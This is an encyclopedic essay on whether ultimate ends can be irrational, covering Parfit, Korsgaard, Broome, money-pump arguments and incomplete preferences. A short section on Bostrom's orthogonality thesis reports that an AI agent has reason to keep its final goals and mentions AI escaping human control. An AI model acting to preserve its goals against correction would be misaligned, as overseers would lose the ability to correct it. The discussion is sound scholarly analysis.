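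Many Humeans would reject the first premise. They think there are no reasons for or against ultimate desires, so having no reason for one is not a fault. Others accept that there can be such reasons but think a desire without any is permissible, just as an act is morally permissible if nothing counts against it. Someone could also reject the second premise. If satisfying a person's desires is good for them, Garfield's hatred of Monday pain gives him a reason to avoid it. This looks circular, since the preference supplies its own justification, but Podgorski replies that a preference can begin arbitrarily and gain support later, once satisfying it would make the person's life go better.

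Podgorski leaves readers to decide whether the argument is weaker than it first appears or whether Garfield is so obviously irrational that these theories must be wrong. Parfit drew the second conclusion about his own example.

Podgorski resists treating the rule against arbitrary differences as part of consistency, understood as a requirement to treat like cases alike. Someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason does not have conflicting preferences, unlike someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, points out that the Tuesday man could treat like cases alike by ceasing to care about pain on any future day, but he would then care even less about his own agony than before. Consistency therefore does not explain what, if anything, is wrong with his indifference.

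Parfit later argued more directly that everyone has a reason to want to avoid future agony. If all reasons come from present desires, a person who doesn't care about future agony has no reason to avoid it. David Sobel suggested a reply for defenders of desire-based reasons. Once the agony begins, the person will want it to stop and so will have a reason to stop it. That later reason may give them a reason to act now. Chappell answers that this provides a reason to avoid the agony but not a reason to *want* to avoid it. Sobel's reply also gives the desire to escape agony no special standing, since an equally strong future desire to count blades of grass would provide just as good a reason.

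### Street's defense

The philosopher Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post replying to Street, explains that she distinguishes two ways of imagining him. In one, his preferences change at midnight, which makes him like several people fighting over one body. The earlier ones plot to make the Tuesday one suffer, and the Tuesday one tries to undo the plot. This makes the example hard to judge because it raises the question of whether he is wronging someone else.

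In the other case, he remains indifferent on Tuesdays too. He feels the pain but is detached from it, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while touching hot coals. Street thinks the man no longer seems obviously irrational when we imagine this in detail. He has little reason to fear Tuesday's pain because it will not make him suffer in the ordinary way.

The blog post replies that this man's experiences differ from one day to the next, so he may care about that difference and not about Tuesdays. To find out, we could offer him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, with a machine that makes the Tuesday suffering feel as bad as it would on any other day, perhaps by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If he picks the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks the intense suffering, his detachment no longer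 makes the choice seem reasonable.

This is a good answer to the comparison with the monk, but it doesn't resolve Parfit's case of the genuinely indifferent man, whose preference most people find senseless but a Humean does not have to call irrational. The blog post's conclusion is based on intuition, and people may not have reliable intuitions about someone so unlike anyone they have met.

Parfit anticipated this worry and compared the case with more familiar attitudes. He imagines a man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks of pain in 11 months, because at half weight the three weeks count as only a week and a half. Many people discount distant pain more gradually, and philosophers have long argued about whether that is rational. The imaginary man differs only in drawing a sharp line. Anyone who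 thinks that he and Garfield are both irrational accepts at least one requirement on ends beyond consistency. The requirement is modest, because it rules out arbitrary lines but does not specify what anyone should want.

### Whether means need authoritative ends

Many people who doubt that reason can judge ends still think it requires them to take the means to their ends. Korsgaard (1997) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that this position is unstable. Suppose a person's end is whatever they want most, and their behavior shows what that is. Then a man who says he wants to write a novel but watches television every evening wants most to watch television, and he is achieving his end. Nobody could fail to take the means to their ends, and a rule that nobody can break gives no guidance. Hubin compares such a rule to the order given by the king in *The Little Prince*, who commands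 the sun to set at the time it will set anyway.

Korsgaard concludes that having an end must be more than having a strong desire. People who will an end commit themselves to it, as if laying down a law for themselves, and take themselves to have a reason to pursue it. The would-be novelist fails to live up to his own commitment. But if there were no reason to write the novel, it would be unclear why he should do what is needed to write it. So she holds that people can be required to take the means to their ends only if there are also some ends they are required to have.

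Hubin agrees that a rule is useful only if people could break it, but he blames the problem on the step that equates what people want with what they do. Humeans don't need that step. The man can want to write a novel more than anything else and still fail to start because he is afraid or lazy.

Other critics doubt that having an end always involves seeing a reason for it. A man who is trying to quit smoking may set out to buy cigarettes even though he sees nothing good about doing so. If he knows he will need his wallet and doesn't bother to take it, his behavior makes as little sense as if he were buying medicine. Korsgaard also argues that someone whom timidity, idleness or depression always knocks off course has no will at all, only a series of desires. This may show why people should not fail constantly, but it does not explain what is wrong with failing once.

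If people have reason to take means only because they have reason to pursue their ends, Korsgaard's critics still have to explain where the reasons for the ends come from. Chappell compares a theory that covers only means to an irrigation system with no water in it. Hubin thinks such complaints misunderstand the purpose of the Humean theory.

A Humean can claim that the would-be novelist's intention and behavior are inconsistent without claiming that he has good reason to write. Only the stronger claim requires an explanation of why wanting to write provides a good reason. Similarly, a logician can show that two beliefs contradict each other without knowing which is true. The man can restore consistency by writing or by giving up the novel. The claim of inconsistency is enough for the view that we judge the rationality of means by the ends they serve.

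James Dreier argues in the opposite direction, that all practical reasons rest on taking means to ends. He starts from a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to accept its conclusion. Achilles persuades the tortoise to accept another premise, that if the first ones are true then the conclusion must be true, but the tortoise still refuses to draw the conclusion, and no further premise helps. Dreier thinks someone who refused to move from ends to means would be in the same position, because nothing anyone said could give them a reason to act. He concludes that all ultimate reasons are instrumental. This does not follow, because although a person may need this ability to respond to any reasons at all, that does not settle which reasons there are.

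### Whether fully rational people would agree

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tried to draw a conclusion about ends from ideas that most Humeans accept. On his account, fully rational people have no false beliefs, know all the relevant facts, and have desires that form a coherent and unified set. Smith claimed that they would all converge on the same desires about what to do in any situation. If so, an ultimate end could be irrational because someone who became fully rational would no longer have it. In support, he noted that people argue about what there is reason to do as though they could reach an answer, and that argument has helped to end some deep disputes, such as the one over slavery. He accepted that without this convergence, there are no reasons of the kind he had in mind.

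But people can make the same desires more coherent in different ways. Another of Parfit's imaginary characters gives generously to victims of fires and floods within a mile of his home, but will not help people a mile and a quarter away. He could remove the arbitrary line by caring about everyone or by caring about no one. Which change fits his other desires better depends on whether he is mostly kind or mostly indifferent to people. Two people who start with very different desires may therefore both become fully coherent and still disagree.

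Past agreement is weak evidence for convergence because the humans who agreed already shared many desires. We can infer little from it about agents whose strange values fit together perfectly, the "ideally coherent eccentrics" of Street's subtitle.

Parfit raises a related problem for any theory that relies on what people would want if they were thinking clearly. Someone with a doomsday machine might know all the facts and still prefer destroying the world to scratching a finger. A theorist could define "thinking clearly" to exclude this preference, but that assumes the preference is irrational instead of showing it. Or the theorist could predict that clear thinking would remove the preference, which might be true, but nobody has found a way to check.

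### How people reason about their ends

Humeans can still accept that people's ends change, because new information can alter what someone wants for its own sake. Someone might long to live by the sea, then lose that desire after spending a winter there. Some philosophers therefore say that people have most reason to do what they would want to do if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly. Parfit calls this the Deliberative Theory. But losing a desire after learning more does not always show that the desire rested on a mistake. For example, a vivid description of digestion might put someone off their dinner.

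Much deliberation about ends consists of making them more specific. Aristotle's doctor takes the goal of healing for granted, but when a patient is dying, the doctor may have to decide whether healing means a longer life or less pain. Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson emphasized this kind of thinking. Wiggins observed that people often begin with a vague idea of what they want, such as an interesting holiday or a satisfying profession. Their main problem is to work out what would count as having it, rather than how to bring it about.

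Richardson proposed judging a more specific version of an end by how well it fits a person's other ends. Suppose someone wants to help people and also wants to see their children every evening. Emergency medicine and teaching both help people, but teaching fits better with being home at night. A moderate Humean can accept this method because it relies on consistency. The method is harder to reconcile with the claim that all deliberation is about means. Teaching could be called a "means" to helping people because it is part of what helping would consist of, but this stretches the word. If two versions of an end fit equally well and the person asks which is more worthwhile, a Humean can say only that they must find out which they prefer.

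Some philosophers have reversed Aristotle's claim. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* credits Kolnai and Bernard Williams with the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, which train goes to Vienna is a factual question, and the practical question is whether to go. Hume would have agreed that finding means is a factual matter, since he thought it meant discovering causes and effects.

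People can also take on a new ultimate end because having it is useful. David Schmidtz described goals that a person can achieve only by acquiring other goals. For example, a retired engineer who lacks a sense of purpose may take up gardening to find something to care about. If this works, she will come to value the garden for itself. Valuing it that way is useful to her because a garden she regarded only as a cure for boredom would probably not hold her interest for long.

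Her reason for acquiring the new end comes from an end she already had, so a Humean can accept this account. She cannot decide to love gardening, any more than Pascal's doubter could decide to believe in God, but she can plant some tomatoes and see whether she comes to love it. Her wish for something to care about may also have come from an earlier choice. But the explanation eventually reaches something she wants without having chosen it for its usefulness, and Hume's question about whether a desire can be irrational applies to that desire.

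### Intelligence and ultimate goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, makes a related claim about artificial minds. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, so Parfit could accept it and still consider the Tuesday man irrational. Bostrom says only that the man could be highly intelligent and takes no position on whether he is irrational.

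In 2022, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected to combining this thesis with the prediction that AI will surpass human beings and escape their control. They argued that the prediction concerns general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the thesis holds only for skill at finding means to a goal. But a mind that can reflect on its goals will not necessarily change them. As Bostrom notes, an agent usually has a reason to keep its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. A sand-counter reflecting on whether to go on counting would judge each option by how much sand it expected to count. It would give up its goal only if reflection could influence it in some other way, for example by revealing a reason that does not depend on what it already wants.

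## What consistency among values requires

On the moderate Humean view, we can criticize a person's ultimate ends only for being inconsistent with one another. But people can want things that compete, or change what they want, without being inconsistent.

### Conflict, change and clashing trade-offs

Someone who values both their work and their children will often have to give up some of one for the other because time is limited. It still makes sense to hold both values, and the person is consistent as long as there is a stable answer to how much of one they would give up for more of the other.

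Changing one's mind is not inconsistent either. Someone who sells a piano after losing interest in music, then buys it back for more when the interest returns, has lost money, but they never held conflicting preferences at the same time. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2018), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, explain that John Broome's theory is mainly about attitudes a person holds at the same time.

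Trading off the same values at different rates is inconsistent. Suppose a transport agency runs two safety programs. One saves a life for every $10 million it spends, and the other saves a life for every $1 million. If the agency moves $10 million from the first program to the second, the first saves one fewer person and the second saves ten more, so the same total spending saves nine more lives.

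This assumes that the agency values all the lives equally, that the programs do not differ in anything else it cares about, and that the cost of saving a life stays the same as money moves between them. If these assumptions hold, no single value of a life can justify the original budget. Spending the last $10 million on the expensive program makes sense only if a life is worth at least $10 million, while not spending another $1 million on the cheap program makes sense only if a life is worth at most $1 million.

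If one of the assumptions is false, the budget may be consistent. For example, the expensive program might protect children, and the agency might value saving one child at least as much as saving ten adults. Consistency also doesn't require the agency to close the expensive program. As the other program grows, its cheap ways to save lives will probably run out, and the agency should stop moving money once saving another life costs the same in both.

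### The axioms and what they prove

Decision theorists express consistency as rules, or axioms, about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is any option with an uncertain outcome, such as leaving the umbrella at home, though a certain outcome also counts as one. There are four standard axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, a person prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
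- Transitivity: whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, with matching rules for indifference.
- Independence: whoever prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same.
- Continuity: if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they prefer A with a small enough risk of C to B, and prefer B to C with a small enough chance of A.

Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives examples of people who break these rules. Someone breaks continuity if they want a second candy bar but would not accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get it. Most people accept such risks, for instance when they cross a road to get to a shop.

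Independence is easier to break. In another of Gustafsson's examples, someone prefers a sure $1 million to a 1 in 2 chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. They also prefer a 1 in 3 chance of $3 million to a 2 in 3 chance of $1 million, because here they might get nothing either way. But the second choice is the first with an added 1 in 3 chance of getting nothing whichever option they pick, so independence requires them to choose the same way in both. No utilities fit both preferences. If getting nothing is worth 0, the first preference implies that $1 million is worth more than half as much to them as $3 million, and the second implies that it is worth less than half.

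In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility for each outcome such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The umbrella example shows how to find these numbers. Carrying the umbrella was worth 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 because the person thought it exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst. Continuity guarantees that such a chance exists for every outcome between the best and the worst. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its matching chance of getting the best outcome rather than the worst, which reduces the whole lottery to a single chance of the best outcome. The person then prefers whichever lottery gives the higher chance.

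The theorem does not show that anyone ought to follow the axioms, or that people who follow them do any calculations. It doesn't restrict what they value either, so someone who wants only to count grains of sand can satisfy all four axioms. And as Elliott Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems*, a separate argument is needed to show that people who break the axioms lose anything.

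### Ends and means

Intentions can be inconsistent too. A person is inconsistent if they intend an end, believe they will achieve it only if they intend a certain means, and do not intend that means.

Examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show why the rule has to be worded so carefully. Someone who intends to go to Alaska need not intend to fly there if they could also go by sea. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth has to intend to use her instruments, but she does not have to intend the pain, even if she knows it will hurt, because the tooth will come out either way. A new doctoral student does not yet have to intend to hand in the final paperwork, as long as she trusts that she will intend to when the time comes.

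The rule forbids a combination of attitudes without requiring any particular one. A ruler who intends to stay in power, and believes that this requires planning to kill a rival, could satisfy the rule by deciding to give up power instead. Broome (1999) argued in *Normative requirements* that requirements of this kind, not reasons, govern correct reasoning.

### The money-pump argument

People can have plausible reasons for preferences that go in a circle. Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. A step up in rank matters more to the academic than $500, but $1,000 matters more than two steps up. They therefore prefer the full professorship to the associate one, the associate to the assistant, and the assistant to the full. A dean who charges $20 per change of contract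 can get the academic to accept three changes that end with the original contract, leaving them $60 poorer.

The same thing can happen to the person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Suppose they have a cup of tea. They pay $1 to swap it for water, $1 to swap the water for coffee, and $1 to swap the coffee for tea. They now have the tea they started with and $3 less. The argument that their preferences are irrational has four premises:

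1. Someone who prefers one drink to another would pay some small amount, here $1, to swap.
2. The tea drinker will therefore accept all three swaps and end up with the same tea and $3 less.
3. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
4. Preferences are irrational if they would force a person to do something irrational in some possible situation.

Under the fourth premise, it doesn't matter how likely the tea drinker is to meet such a trader. Gustafsson defends the premise on the grounds that being rational should not depend on luck. The argument is therefore about what is wrong with circular preferences, and whether people who have them lose money in practice is a separate question.

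### Traders who look ahead

Someone who knows in advance what the offers will be won't accept all three swaps. They can see that if they swap their water for coffee in the second offer, they will then pay to swap the coffee for tea. They prefer water to tea, so they refuse the second offer. They make only the first swap and end up with a drink they like better than the one they started with.

Other money pumps work even on people who look ahead. Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz defend one kind in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020). Gustafsson's book includes a version with three offers, in which the tea drinker starts with tea and accepting any offer ends the trading.

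| Offer | Result of accepting | Expected result of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay $1 to end the trading | Tea and $1 less | Coffee | Accept |
| 2. Swap the tea for coffee | Coffee | Water | Accept |
| 3. Swap the tea for water | Water | Tea | Accept |

The table is easiest to follow from the bottom up. If the tea drinker reached the third offer, they would swap the tea for water. The second offer is therefore a choice between coffee and water, and they would take the coffee. That makes the first offer a choice between paying $1 to keep the tea and ending up with coffee. They prefer the tea, so they pay the $1, though they could have kept the tea for free by refusing all three offers.

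Earlier pumps of this type relied on the questionable assumption that people would keep trusting themselves to choose rationally even right after making an irrational choice. This pump avoids that assumption because every choice the tea drinker expects to make ends the trading.

Gustafsson accepts that paying $1 is sensible for someone who knows they would otherwise end up with coffee. But he thinks the fault lies in the preferences, because they are the reason the tea drinker cannot count on keeping the tea.

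A similar argument supports independence. Suppose the person who prefers a sure $1 million to a 1 in 2 chance of $3 million has a ticket for a two-stage lottery. They have a 2 in 3 chance of getting through the first stage, and the second gives them a 1 in 2 chance of $3 million. If they get through the first stage, a trader will offer them a sure $1 million in place of the second. They know they would accept, which would turn the ticket into a 2 in 3 chance of $1 million. But they now prefer the 1 in 3 chance of $3 million they already have. So they pay the trader $1 not to make the offer, even though they could keep the ticket for free and turn the offer down.

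Some critics say money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers could exploit anyone. Suppose a trader keeps offering a person more money, but will take it all back and charge a fee if the person never stops accepting. Someone who prefers more money to less seems bound to accept every offer and lose. Gustafsson replies that this person can see from the start that accepting every offer would leave them worse off than refusing the first, so they can't be required to accept them all. He tentatively suggests that they should walk away at once. They would then miss a sure gain, so his argument counts only paying for what one could have kept as irrational, not every missed gain.

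### Sticking to a plan

The tea drinker could also avoid paying by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson rejects six versions of this reply. The difficulty comes at the third offer, when the tea drinker has tea and could swap it for water.

If they still prefer water, refusing means choosing what they like less. If the plan has changed their preferences and they no longer prefer water, they have escaped only by giving up their circular preferences, which they should do according to the argument. They might instead value keeping to a plan for its own sake and prefer tea with the plan kept to water with the plan broken. Gustafsson answers that their reasons for making the plan no longer apply by then, so it is irrational to care about keeping to it.

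A Humean will find that last answer hard to accept, because it criticizes an ultimate end. People do care about keeping their resolutions, and Gustafsson acknowledges that limiting what they may care about goes beyond a purely formal theory.

But some limit on which differences make outcomes distinct seems necessary. Someone might prefer staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. If they think staying home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering, then staying home rather than mountaineering is a different outcome from staying home rather than visiting Rome, and their preferences do not form a circle. If any difference could count, however, the tea drinker could claim that tea chosen over coffee is a different outcome from tea chosen over water, and nobody would ever be inconsistent.

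Gustafsson's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This supports Broome's claim that nobody can check preferences for consistency without first judging some of them irrational. A moderate Humean could answer that only the differences a person cares about count. Someone who sincerely cared about which drink they had turned down would then be consistent, but most people with circular preferences could not honestly claim to care about such things.

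### When a person cannot rank two options

Competing values sometimes leave people unable to rank their options. Mandler (2025) explains in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* that this can happen when a person considers several conflicting rankings of the options reasonable.

Being unable to rank two things is different from being indifferent between them. Thornley suggests telling the two apart by making one of the things slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot if it gets an extra dollar. But someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against their lost wedding album may still be unable to rank them if the egg comes with a dollar.

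Someone with a gap like this violates completeness and can also lose money. Suppose they have the egg, and a trader offers to swap it for the album, then to swap the album back for the egg if they pay a dollar. They have no preference against either swap, so they might accept both and end up with the egg and a dollar less. Unlike the tea drinker, they could refuse either swap without going against their preferences.

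Thornley therefore proposes a cautious rule that people should never choose an option that is worse, by their own preferences, than one they have already turned down. Someone who has given up the egg for the album will then refuse to take the egg back if doing so leaves them a dollar poorer. Thornley shows that the rule never makes people choose against their preferences if those preferences are transitive and they know which offers are coming. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C. If they have turned down A and only B and C remain, the rule excludes B. But C is also worse than A, so a person who looked ahead would not have turned down A, since doing so could lead only to something worse.

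In the comments on Thornley's essay, Gustafsson objected that this is another way of sticking to a plan. Once the person has swapped the egg for the album, they can no longer have the egg without losing a dollar, so having had that option earlier is no reason to refuse the second swap. Gustafsson has a longer money pump that forces people with gaps in their preferences to pay, but it also assumes that only the options still available matter.

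Thornley answered that the essay was about what advanced AI systems will do, not about what rationality requires. Thornley examined the "coherence theorems" that writers on AI safety often cite as proof that an agent will choose options that are worse by its own standards unless it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, and found that none of them proves this. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. An AI system could have incomplete preferences and avoid losses by following the cautious rule, whether or not rationality requires it to follow that rule.

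Rohin Shah replied in the comments with a short proof that an agent cannot have circular preferences if it puts a price on every possible change and nobody can pump money from it. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. Shah agreed that completeness is open to doubt, though he thought others had already made this criticism.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences will choose options that are worse by their own standards. For example, they can miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose the trader will swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg plus a dollar. Someone who makes only swaps they prefer will refuse the first one and never get the dollar.

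Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) answers this with a rule for choosing between whole plans, which excludes any plan that is worse than another available one. Petersen proves that people who follow the rule neither accept sure losses nor pass up sure gains. Petersen also proves that following it does not gradually fill any of the gaps in their preferences, as long as no new options appear. In Petersen's example, a mule that cannot rank hay and water sets off toward the hay. An observer can now predict where the mule will end up, but that does not mean it prefers hay.

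The case for completeness is therefore much weaker than the case against circular preferences. Gustafsson's arguments against the tea drinker's preferences and the pair of choices about $3 million do not rely on completeness, but his arguments for the full versions of transitivity, independence and continuity do. Anyone who rejects completeness can resist those arguments. A person who arbitrarily fills the gaps in their preferences may also end up with circular ones.

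### Which value to give up

People who discover an inconsistency in their values have to change something, but there is more than one way to fix it. The tea drinker can become consistent by reversing any one of their three preferences, and each change puts a different drink first. The transport agency can move its money or decide that the lives saved by the expensive program matter ten times as much.

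Reasoning alone may not solve this problem. On Broome's account, reasoning forms new attitudes from ones a person already has. It can lead someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water to prefer tea to water. But if they already prefer water to tea, they now have two opposite preferences. Dietrich and colleagues prove that such reasoning can bring a person to satisfy rules that require a further attitude, such as transitivity, but cannot by itself remove contradictions or fill every gap in their attitudes.

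One well-known method for deciding what to change is reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman argued in the 1950s that people justify rules of logic by comparing them with the inferences they accept and adjusting each to fit the other. John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and gave it its name in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgments about particular cases and general principles that might explain them. When a judgment and a principle clash, they revise whichever seems less credible, check the change against their other beliefs and values, and continue until all of these fit together.

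Suppose officials at the transport agency believe all lives matter equally but feel it would be wrong to cut the expensive program. They could ask why they feel this way. If the only reason is that the accidents it prevents get more attention in the news, they will probably decide to move the money. If the reason is that it protects children from reckless drivers, they may decide the principle of equal value was too simple. They would then have to ask whether they think saving one child matters as much as saving ten adults, and whether they would accept the same ratio in a hospital.

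Like making desires more coherent, this method does not guarantee agreement, and someone who starts with cruel judgments may only make them more consistent. Defenders recommend also considering rival moral theories and how one came to hold one's judgments, which can expose a prejudice. But this works only if the person has other beliefs or values that count against the prejudice. A moderate Humean can accept this limit, because the method still helps people work out what their own values support. The method will not satisfy someone who agrees with Parfit, since the man who ignores future Tuesdays could use it and still choose the agony.

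## Three objections to the demand for consistency

The only demand a moderate Humean makes on people's ultimate ends is that they be consistent with one another. Some critics say the demand is empty because any set of preferences is consistent under some description. Others say that inconsistency does little harm, or that nobody has a reason to avoid it for its own sake.

### Whether any preferences can be made consistent

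The economist Amartya Sen described a guest whose friend offers two pieces of fruit and keeps the one the guest leaves. The guest chooses a big apple over an orange and the orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when offered both apples. These choices seem to form a circle. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) explains Sen's solution, which is to include politeness in the description of the outcomes.

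Taking the big apple is rude if it leaves the friend with the small one, but not if it leaves the orange. If taking it rudely and taking it politely count as different outcomes, the guest's preferences are not circular. The guest ranks taking the big apple politely first, then the orange, then the small apple, and taking the big apple rudely last.

The traveler who prefers home to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home is Broome's example, Maurice. Maurice thinks staying home is cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. He therefore ranks staying home instead of visiting Rome first, then visiting Rome, then mountaineering, and staying home instead of mountaineering last. He seems to be doing the same thing as the guest.

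Broome asks, "Where will it all end?" The tea drinker with circular preferences could use the same method by describing each drink together with the one they turned down, which turns three drinks into six outcomes.

| Choice | Preferred outcome | Other outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tea or coffee | Tea instead of coffee | Coffee instead of tea |
| Coffee or water | Coffee instead of water | Water instead of coffee |
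| Water or tea | Water instead of tea | Tea instead of water |

Transitivity applies only when the same outcome appears in two preferences. Each outcome in the table appears only once, so the tea drinker breaks no rule. Broome's argument against the moderate Humean starts from this observation:

1. If any difference can make two outcomes distinct, people can redescribe every circle away, and transitivity rules out nothing.
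2. A rule about which differences count must declare some particular preferences irrational.
3. A moderate Humean believes that no preference is irrational on its own.
4. So a moderate Humean has to accept that transitivity rules out nothing.

Broome considers two rules of the kind the second premise describes. The first, which Gustafsson uses, treats outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. If looking like a coward is no reason to prefer one way of staying home to another, the two ways count as one outcome and Maurice's preferences are circular again. The second rule lets Maurice distinguish the two ways but requires him to be indifferent between them, which he can't be if he ranks one at the top of his list and the other at the bottom. Both rules forbid a preference whatever his other preferences are, and a Humean thinks rationality can't forbid a preference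 on those terms.

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome concludes that the moderate Humean must either give up the Humean view or become an extreme Humean, who thinks no pattern of preferences is irrational. The rule about means, as Broome states it, is that it is irrational to prefer an action that leads to a worse result by your own preferences, provided you have no preference between the actions themselves. Someone who chooses the worse means can similarly avoid this rule by claiming to like that action for its own sake.

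James Dreier tried to rescue the moderate view by asking what Maurice cares about. If Maurice never noticed the circle, or doesn't care which trip he gives up by staying home, his preferences are irrational. If he does care, they may be rational. To find out, Dreier would have him imagine choosing between mountaineering and a stay at home where the trip he had turned down was Rome. Nobody could face this choice in real life. But if Maurice would rather stay home in the imagined case, the fear of looking like a coward explains why he otherwise prefers mountaineering.

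Mamou objects with the example of another traveler, Mauricette, who has the same three preferences for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But if she went to Rome when she could have stayed home, she would be homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. She would still choose mountaineering over home in Dreier's imaginary case, so she fails his test, although her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's.

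Dreier could answer that we should ask Mauricette about Rome rather than home. She would rather visit Rome when the alternative is mountaineering than when it is staying home, and this difference removes the circle in her preferences. In general, the test is whether a person cares about the difference that would make their preferences consistent. Mamou thinks it is too much to ask people to check all such imaginary comparisons before they count as rational, but they would need to check only when their preferences seemed to form a circle.

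It is harder for anyone else to tell whether Maurice is sincere, since nobody can offer him a choice between the two ways of staying home. Philip Pettit argued that people are moved by the properties of their options, such as being polite, and that decision theory has to rely on everyday psychology to say which outcomes are the same. Mamou finds that conclusion unconvincing, but the point about properties may still help, because the same property can matter in many choices. If Maurice hates looking like a coward, he should also be reluctant to refuse a steep ski run or a dare. If he refuses them cheerfully, his reason for staying home is probably an excuse.

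Mamou's own reply is that when we describe a decision, we assume the description includes everything the person cares about. In a textbook problem about betting on the color of a ball, we assume that people care only about the money, not about how pretty the ball is. Maurice can describe his situation with three outcomes or with four, but these descriptions can't both be complete. He is irrational if the three-outcome description is complete, but not if the four-outcome one is. Mamou thinks decision theory and the moderate Humean view apply only after someone has settled on a description, so neither needs a rule for which redescriptions are allowed.

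Mamou illustrates the point with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. Most participants preferred a program that would save 200 people to one with a 1 in 3 chance of saving everyone and a 2 in 3 chance of saving no one. When the wording described deaths instead, most preferred the gamble (a 1 in 3 chance that nobody would die and a 2 in 3 chance that all 600 would) to the certainty that 400 would die. The two pairs of programs are the same if people care only about how many live and die. If they also care whether a program "saves" people or merely lets fewer die, the choices could be consistent, but probably few people would say they care about this after seeing both versions side by side.

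Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory does not avoid the problem, even though it gives an option the same value however finely one divides it into cases. Suppose Maurice values staying home at 10 if he doesn't look like a coward and at 2 if he does, Rome at 8 and mountaineering at 5. If the two ways of staying home are equally likely, staying home in general is worth 6, between Rome and mountaineering, and the three values do not form a circle. But Maurice always knows which trip he is turning down, so he compares the trips with 10 or 2, never with 6. Jeffrey's theory does not determine whether he should care about the difference between the two ways of staying home.

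Mamou admits that there may still be a good argument against the Humean, based on how to choose a description. A Humean can accept the requirement if a description must include whatever the person cares about, but Broome is right if it may include only what is worth caring about.

The first of these options saves a weaker version of the demand for consistency. Any odd pattern of choices could be consistent for someone who cares about the right differences, but it doesn't follow that everyone who chooses that way is consistent. A tea drinker who doesn't care which drink they turned down still has circular preferences, which transitivity rules out. But a moderate Humean can't tell from choices alone that someone is irrational, and has to accept that a person who sincerely cared about such differences would not be irrational.

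### Whether inconsistency does any harm

If traders can pump money out of people with circular preferences, there should be people who have lost money this way. Arkes and colleagues searched the research literature for them and found 107 articles, none of which showed anyone repeatedly losing money because of circular preferences among three or more options.

They also searched for research on preference reversals, in which people rank two options differently depending on how the question is asked. The best-known example, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, uses two bets.

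| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 in 36 to win $4 | 1 in 36 to lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 to win $16 | 25 in 36 to lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people would rather play the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, perhaps because a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3. A trader could sell them the long shot for $5, swap it for the safe bet, which they prefer, and buy the safe bet back for $3. They would then have no bet and $2 less. This assumes they would pay as much for a bet as they would ask for it.

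Economists call this kind of trading arbitrage. Of the 1,036 articles the second search found, only four tested whether preference reversals cost people anything in this way. In a 2003 study by Todd Cherry and colleagues, the reversal rate started at 33 percent, fell by half after three rounds of arbitrage, and was below 5 percent after nine. In a later study by Cherry and Jason Shogren, all but 2 of 54 participants had stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds.

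In a 1990 study by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, reversals fell from 39 to 5 after at most two arbitrage trades. In a group with no limit on trades, they fell from 55 to 1 after three. In the earliest study, from 1985, arbitrage cut the average loss from each reversal by 39 percent but did not make reversals less common, though they were already rare.

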